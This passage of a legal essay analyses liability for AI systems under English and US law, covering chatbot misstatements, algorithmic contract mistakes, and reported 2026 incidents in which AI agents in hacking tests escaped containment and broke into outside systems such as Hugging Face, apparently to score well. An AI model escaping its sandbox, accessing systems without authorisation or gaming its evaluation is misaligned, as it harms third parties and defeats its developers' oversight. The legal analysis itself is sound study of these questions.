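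The investment firm has a worse problem, because nobody there believed that the fund could not lose money. Good test results might justify a belief that the chatbot was generally reliable, but the Act requires belief in "the facts represented". The firm could argue that trusting a reliable source amounts to believing whatever it produces. That argument might work for an obscure figure the staff had no view on, such as the fund's return in 2019, but it would fail for a statement they all knew was false. The lack of human awareness that protects the firm from a fraud conviction therefore leaves it without a defence under the Act.

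Proving fraud would add little to the customer's compensation, because the Court of Appeal held in *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991) that damages under section 2(1) follow the generous rules for deceit. If the firm had been recommending another company's fund, the customer's contract would probably be with that company, so section 2(1) would not apply and the claim against the firm would have to be in negligence. A forecast, such as "this fund should do well", might also fall outside the section because it might not be a statement of fact.

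| Wrong | What must be proved | About whom | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | No honest belief in the statement, and an intention that the customer rely on it | A human involved with the chatbot, who may be junior | Claim fails unless someone knew of the false answers or did not care about their truth |
| Fraud by false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and intention to gain or cause loss | A human; to convict the firm as well, usually a senior manager | No conviction unless someone dishonestly let the false answers continue |
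| Negligent misstatement | Duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | The firm, through its decisions on design, testing and deployment | Depends on how well the firm tested and monitored answers about risk |
| Misrepresentation Act, section 2(1) | A false statement of fact that led to the contract and caused loss; the firm must then prove reasonable belief | The firm and those whose belief counts as its own | Claim succeeds |

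Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, said that, in general, businesses are likely to be liable if they use a chatbot to give consumers false information that harms them. His speech is not a judgment, but the example supports his view.

### Contracts between machines

English courts have accepted that software can make a binding contract without any human knowing about it at the time. In *Software Solutions Partners v HM Customs and Excise* (2007), the High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that their brokers' software generated automatically from agreed criteria. Knowledge does matter when one party is mistaken about a term, because the contract is void if the other party knew of the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller mistakenly offered hare skins at a price per pound instead of per piece. The buyer could not enforce the bargain, because he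 must have realised the error. If a computer program had accepted the offer, a court would have had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It does not bind English courts, but the Taskforce left contract formation by AI out of its Statement, so English lawyers have little guidance that applies more directly.

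Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it, which keep a market supplied with offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed its own orders, and over the next six days the number of available orders fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had too few market orders to work from and so used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

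In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, when the ether's market value was about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had mistakenly believed they were paying close to the market price.

The majority held that where deterministic programs make a contract, a court must examine whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether the programmer was trying to exploit the mistake. The relevant period ran from when the program was written until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer was Maxime Boonen, one of its directors. He had first set the fallback price very high, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and never saw a real possibility of trades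 at that price. The judge called the programming opportunistic but "in no respect sinister". The mistake defence failed, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

Two academics, Low and Mik, had criticised the trial judge's similar approach as unrealistic, since a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. They also recognised that looking only at what the traders knew when the contract was made would exempt every algorithmic trader from the doctrine. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had the *type* of mistake in mind. Recklessness in the investor example is similar, because a director can foresee false messages without foreseeing any particular one.

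Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He proposed adapting the rules to computerised trading, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) records. Under his approach, a court could set the contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. A price 250 times the market rate passes that test fairly easily. But he relied on equity, the body of rules that lets courts relieve unfairness in the ordinary law, and an English court might not be free to follow him. The majority noted that, on the balance of English authority, courts have no equitable power to set aside a contract for one party's mistake.

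The majority's test suits software like B2C2's, which always produces the same output from the same input and cannot develop its own responses. A court could ask Boonen why he chose the number 10. With a learning system, the price results from training and nobody chooses it. A developer that has never heard of the deployer's market may have done the training. The problem remains even if the system's output is repeatable, because an engineer can set a language model to give the same answer to the same question every time without having chosen or foreseen that answer.

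Commenting on the trial ruling, Kingsley Napley thought the case might have been much harder if B2C2's software had set its own price limits. The firm also quoted Lord Briggs, who was confident in *Warner-Lambert v Generics* (2018) that courts used to identifying a company's governing mind would manage with computers too. *Tesco* and *Barclays* give some reason to doubt this.

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent learns that a supplier's website often drops a digit from its prices after midnight, and starts placing its orders then. No human at the manufacturer or the developer has thought of this. The contracts would probably stand under the majority's test, because even if the supplier proved that the developer *ought* to have foreseen such behaviour, it would still have to show that a human was acting to take advantage of the mistake. The supplier would probably get its money back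 under Lord Mance's test. Diamantis would reach a similar result by treating the agent's information as the manufacturer's knowledge.

The majority objected that Lord Mance's approach gives the parties a last look at the terms, which they gave up when they let software trade for them. This objection is persuasive when the parties are professional traders, who need to know that a completed trade is final, but less so when a supplier's website has a fault, because the supplier never agreed to let customers' software search for its errors.

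One part of the majority's test would work well for learning systems. It counts what the programmer "or the person running the algorithm" finds out before the contract is made. If the manufacturer's purchasing manager notices the midnight prices in the accounts and lets the agent carry on in order to profit from them, the supplier can rely on the manager's knowledge to challenge every later order.

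## Computer break-ins by AI agents and proposals for reform

In 2026, AI agents being tested by several developers entered computer systems they had not been given access to. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later made similar disclosures (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). The developers say no human told the agents to do this.

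*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. The substitution would also matter legally, because American federal law generally makes a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an employee, so prosecutors must look for a guilty mind among the people who ran the test.

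### What the hacking statutes require

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists its principal offences: intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one with intent to defraud, and knowingly transmitting code and thereby intentionally causing damage. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

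OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so its staff wanted the agents to attack something, but the intended targets were practice problems inside a closed environment, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands.

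Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 produces a similar result. The defendant must cause a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data, and must know that the access is unauthorised. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone had Hugging Face in mind. For hacking, this resolves the doubt about "particular statements" that the Law Commission raised in its investor example. It does not help the prosecutor if the defendant expected the agents to stay inside the test. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya accordingly doubts that the required intention existed. The wider meaning of intention in *Woollin* would help only if a break-out was virtually certain and someone at the company knew it.

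### The argument from foreseeability

Some lawyers, however, argue that the important decisions came before the agents started work. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting anyone bitten but knowing that tigers bite. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set the models to exploit software weaknesses, with one restricted link to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could call that reckless, the word used in section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA.

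The difficulty is that recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. The subsection covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and *as a result* recklessly causes damage. The argument therefore assumes intentional access, which is the hardest point to prove. Similarly, section 3 of the English Act allows recklessness about impairing a computer, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised.

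The precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on do not remove this difficulty. In *United States v Morris* (1991), Morris, a graduate student, had released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and disabled many of them. The appeal court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent a customer's car a software update, which had effects the company did not want. A developer that believed its agents were confined has a defence that neither Morris nor Porsche had.

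That defence weakens with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. Mishcon de Reya likewise expect the next organisation to find it harder to plead ignorance. They are right about awareness of risk, but a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that its own will. Proving that would take more specific evidence. If engineers discover that a test network is connected to the internet, see an agent use the connection to enter a stranger's computer, and rerun the test unchanged, a jury could well find that they intended the next intrusion.

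The developers' positions also differ. OpenAI knew about its one restricted link. Anthropic's staff had told the models they had no internet access, but the company said a configuration error had left test environments online. It discovered the intrusions only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure. On those facts, Anthropic looks careless about its network settings, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone there consciously took the risk.

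Nelson's tiger analogy supports civil liability better than it supports a hacking conviction. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger in England is liable for the harm it does, with few exceptions, however securely it was kept. The keeper's state of mind is irrelevant because the victim is claiming compensation, not accusing the keeper of carrying out the attack.

### Whose access it was

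A court has to decide who accessed the computer before it asks what a defendant intended. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, addressed this issue on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome on its site. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Perplexity continued anyway and avoided Amazon's block by not identifying the assistant to the site. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

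The appeal court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's central finding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution, a further reason to read a criminal statute narrowly.

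McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision is narrow. The judges ruled only on "access" under the hacking statutes on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw), but the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

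The decision gives developers little protection for the break-ins. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked Comet to shop. In the tests, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so if a tool's access belongs to the person using it, the access to Hugging Face arguably belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that Comet's users choose to visit Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to visit Hugging Face. The court relied partly on the fact that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Even if OpenAI lost that argument, a prosecutor would have to prove intention.

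### Charges and California's suit

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no one had faced criminal charges over the break-ins by 13 October 2026. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude a test that went wrong. An executive order of June 2026 tells prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but it cannot change what they have to prove.

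Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must still prove a violation, including intentional access, because the statute gives a claim only to those who suffer loss "by reason of a violation". Ordinary negligence is a better fit because it doesn't require proof of intent.

California brought a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To establish this, California must prove in substance that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape of this kind, that its precautions fell below the standard the law required, and that this failure led to the break-in. It does not have to prove that anyone wanted the agents to leave the test. Intention would become an issue only if the state based part of its case on a breach of the hacking statutes.

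### Keeping the law as it is

Mark Dsouza, a criminal lawyer at University College London, argues in *Don't Panic* that existing criminal law can cope with AI if courts concentrate on the human decision to deploy it. Under this approach, courts considering the break-ins would ask what the people who approved the tests knew about the agents, the safeguards and the connection to the internet. A manager who used the test as cover for stealing Hugging Face's data would be guilty of an ordinary hacking offence, while one who honestly thought the environment was sealed would not.

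Requiring proof of an intention to gain access would leave some reckless managers unpunished, but others could be convicted of different offences in English law. Under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, a person commits public nuisance if their act causes serious harm, or a risk of serious harm, to the public or a section of it, and they intended that consequence or were reckless about it. Serious harm includes damage to property. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers, and the director who approved the test had been reckless about that, a prosecutor could rely on this offence without proving an intention to gain access. If a patient died, the prosecutor could also consider gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require awareness of the risk.

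The Hugging Face break-in would be a weak case of public nuisance, because the agents took information from one company and caused the public little disruption. The gap that remains in England is narrower than it appears from the hacking statute alone, and consists mainly of reckless intrusions that do not seriously harm the public. Dsouza's supporters could say that compensation is enough for those. That answer is less convincing when an agent has copied a company's secrets, since the harm to the company may be large and permanent even if the public is not seriously harmed.

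### Changing what must be proved

A legislature could instead create an offence that fits the developer's conduct. Mishcon de Reya raise the possibility of making it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real cyber harm. Nobody released the agents in the 2026 tests, however, so an offence limited to release would not cover the incidents that prompted the proposal. A test based on the capability to cause harm would also cover every strong general-purpose model. A workable offence would have to target running such a system without reasonable containment.

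Under a recklessness standard, whether anyone at OpenAI had been reckless about the restricted link would depend on the company's internal warnings and risk assessments. Under a negligence standard, the prosecutor could rely on what a competent developer would have realised, so cases against both OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to prove.

English law already goes further for dogs, since the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits an offence without proof of fault. There is a limit, however. In *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), where the police had broken down the door and let the dog out, the Court of Appeal required some act or omission by the owner that contributed to the situation. A similar limit for AI would protect a developer whose containment failed only because an outsider sabotaged it.

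In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers of AI agents liable to prosecution and civil claims. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew, *or should have known*, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable measures against it. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that agents in a hacking test might be able to hack, so the trial would be about whether its containment was reasonable.

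Accounts of the operator's liability differ. In 葉's version, operators are liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless deployment. The difference could decide a case, because few people who run a test *know* that it will end in a break-in, while some may be aware that it could.

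A serious objection to the bill's developer provision is that it would allow criminal convictions for carelessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, a severe penalty for failing to notice a faulty network setting. The provision might also discourage developers from testing their agents for hacking abilities, because testing gives them the knowledge that makes them liable. The words "should have known" reduce the incentive not to test, because they also cover developers that avoid finding out. Congress could reduce it further by reserving prison for people who were aware of the danger and limiting careless companies' liability to fines and damages. Ohm urged strict liability for developers, which would end arguments about what they knew.

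California has already made a smaller change. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence to a civil claim, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that others were at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI therefore could not use the agents' autonomy as a defence, but Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence.

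A defendant can still make nearly the same argument by claiming that the agents' behaviour was too unusual for anyone to have foreseen, so critics can fairly say that the law changes little. But OpenAI would then need to explain, with evidence, what it expected the agents to do and why, and could not rely on their independence alone. The law also refers to harm to "the plaintiff", so OpenAI might dispute whether it applies when the state sues on the public's behalf. The law has no effect on prosecutions.

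### Reading intention from behaviour

Another group of proposals starts from the agents' conduct. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) adapts the common law's categories so that a court or engineer can test whether a system acted with intent. His definition of direct intent has four conditions. An agent directly intends a result by performing an action if:

- it could have chosen a different action;
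- it is capable of observing or inferring the result;
- by its own current estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result; and
- it aims at or desires the result.

Ashton also defines means-end intent, which covers a result that an agent brings about in order to achieve something else. This definition suits the break-ins better, because the OpenAI agents were trying to score well and Mishcon de Reya describe the intrusion as a step towards obtaining the answers. Investigators could test that account by repeating the exercise in a secure environment with a simulated outside system and giving some agents the answers at the start. If those agents left the outside system alone and the rest attacked it, the original break-in was probably a means of scoring well.

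Hacking offences also require knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and the incidents differ on this point. In some prompts, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation. Techdirt argues that the models could reasonably treat the way out of the simulation as part of it. If so, they may have intended the access without "knowing" that a real organisation had not permitted it. A functional test of intent that ignored this distinction would hold software to a stricter standard than the law applies to people.

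Ashton defines intent separately from blame, which limits his proposal. Even if the OpenAI agents met all of his conditions for intent, they could not be defendants, and their intention would not be the company's unless the law adopted something like Diamantis's theory that a company's mind can include its algorithms. Ashton's definitions are more immediately useful to designers, who must say what it means to intend a result before they can instruct a system not to.

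The *Operational Agency* framework (2026) is meant to connect an AI system's behaviour to humans without making the system a defendant. It uses three features of the system as evidence. Goal-directedness stands in for intent, the capacity to predict stands in for foresight, and safety design bears on the care taken. A court would then trace how developers, deployers and users contributed to each feature. For Hugging Face, the court would look at who set the agents' goal, who reduced their safeguards, and who approved the connection.

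This is a sensible way to organise an investigation, but a system's goal-directedness is poor evidence of what a human intended. If a system breaks into a company to get a high score, that shows its training made it persistent, not that an engineer wanted a break-in. The effort to confine the agents suggests that the engineers did not want one. Supporters can reply that the evidence is only a starting point and that a developer may rebut it with its own records. That reply works for recklessness and negligence, because weak containment is harder to excuse when an agent is known to be persistent. But if the offence requires intention, a court would risk convicting engineers for a purpose that only the software had.

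### Making the AI system answerable

If the agents had the guilty purpose, one could try to punish them, an option Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The usual objection is that an AI system has no guilty mind and cannot deserve punishment. Abbott and Sarch reply that companies can be convicted, a point Diamantis can also make, and that some offences require no fault. A conviction might also express public condemnation and encourage developers to be careful. They therefore think a coherent case can be made for punishing AI.

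They nevertheless reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes and could have serious drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, with wider civil liability if necessary. The Hugging Face incident supports their conclusion. About 1,200 agents took part, according to 葉, and a court would have to decide whether to convict each agent or the model they all ran on. It could order OpenAI to delete the model, but the burden would fall on OpenAI, which a court could have punished directly if it had been at fault under the law.

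The Law Commission discusses the related idea of giving AI systems legal personality. A system that was a legal person could itself be liable, which would close the liability gap by definition. Separate personality might also encourage innovation by limiting developers' liability, much as forming a company limits the liability of its shareholders. But it could also let people who profit from AI systems use them to avoid liability. The Commission regarded legal personality as a radical step and did not recommend it.

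In the case of the break-ins, there is a serious worry that legal personality for AI agents would shield the developer from liability. If the agents had been legal persons with no assets, Hugging Face would have had a claim against defendants who could not pay, and OpenAI would have had a new argument that the agents alone were responsible. Parliament could require each system to carry insurance or hold money in reserve, and could keep the developer liable alongside it. Compensation would then be available, but the developer or deployer would have to fund it. A law that made those companies strictly liable and required them to insure could achieve the same without creating a new kind of person. Even if agents were legal persons, a prosecutor who charged one with hacking would still have to prove what the agent itself intended and knew.
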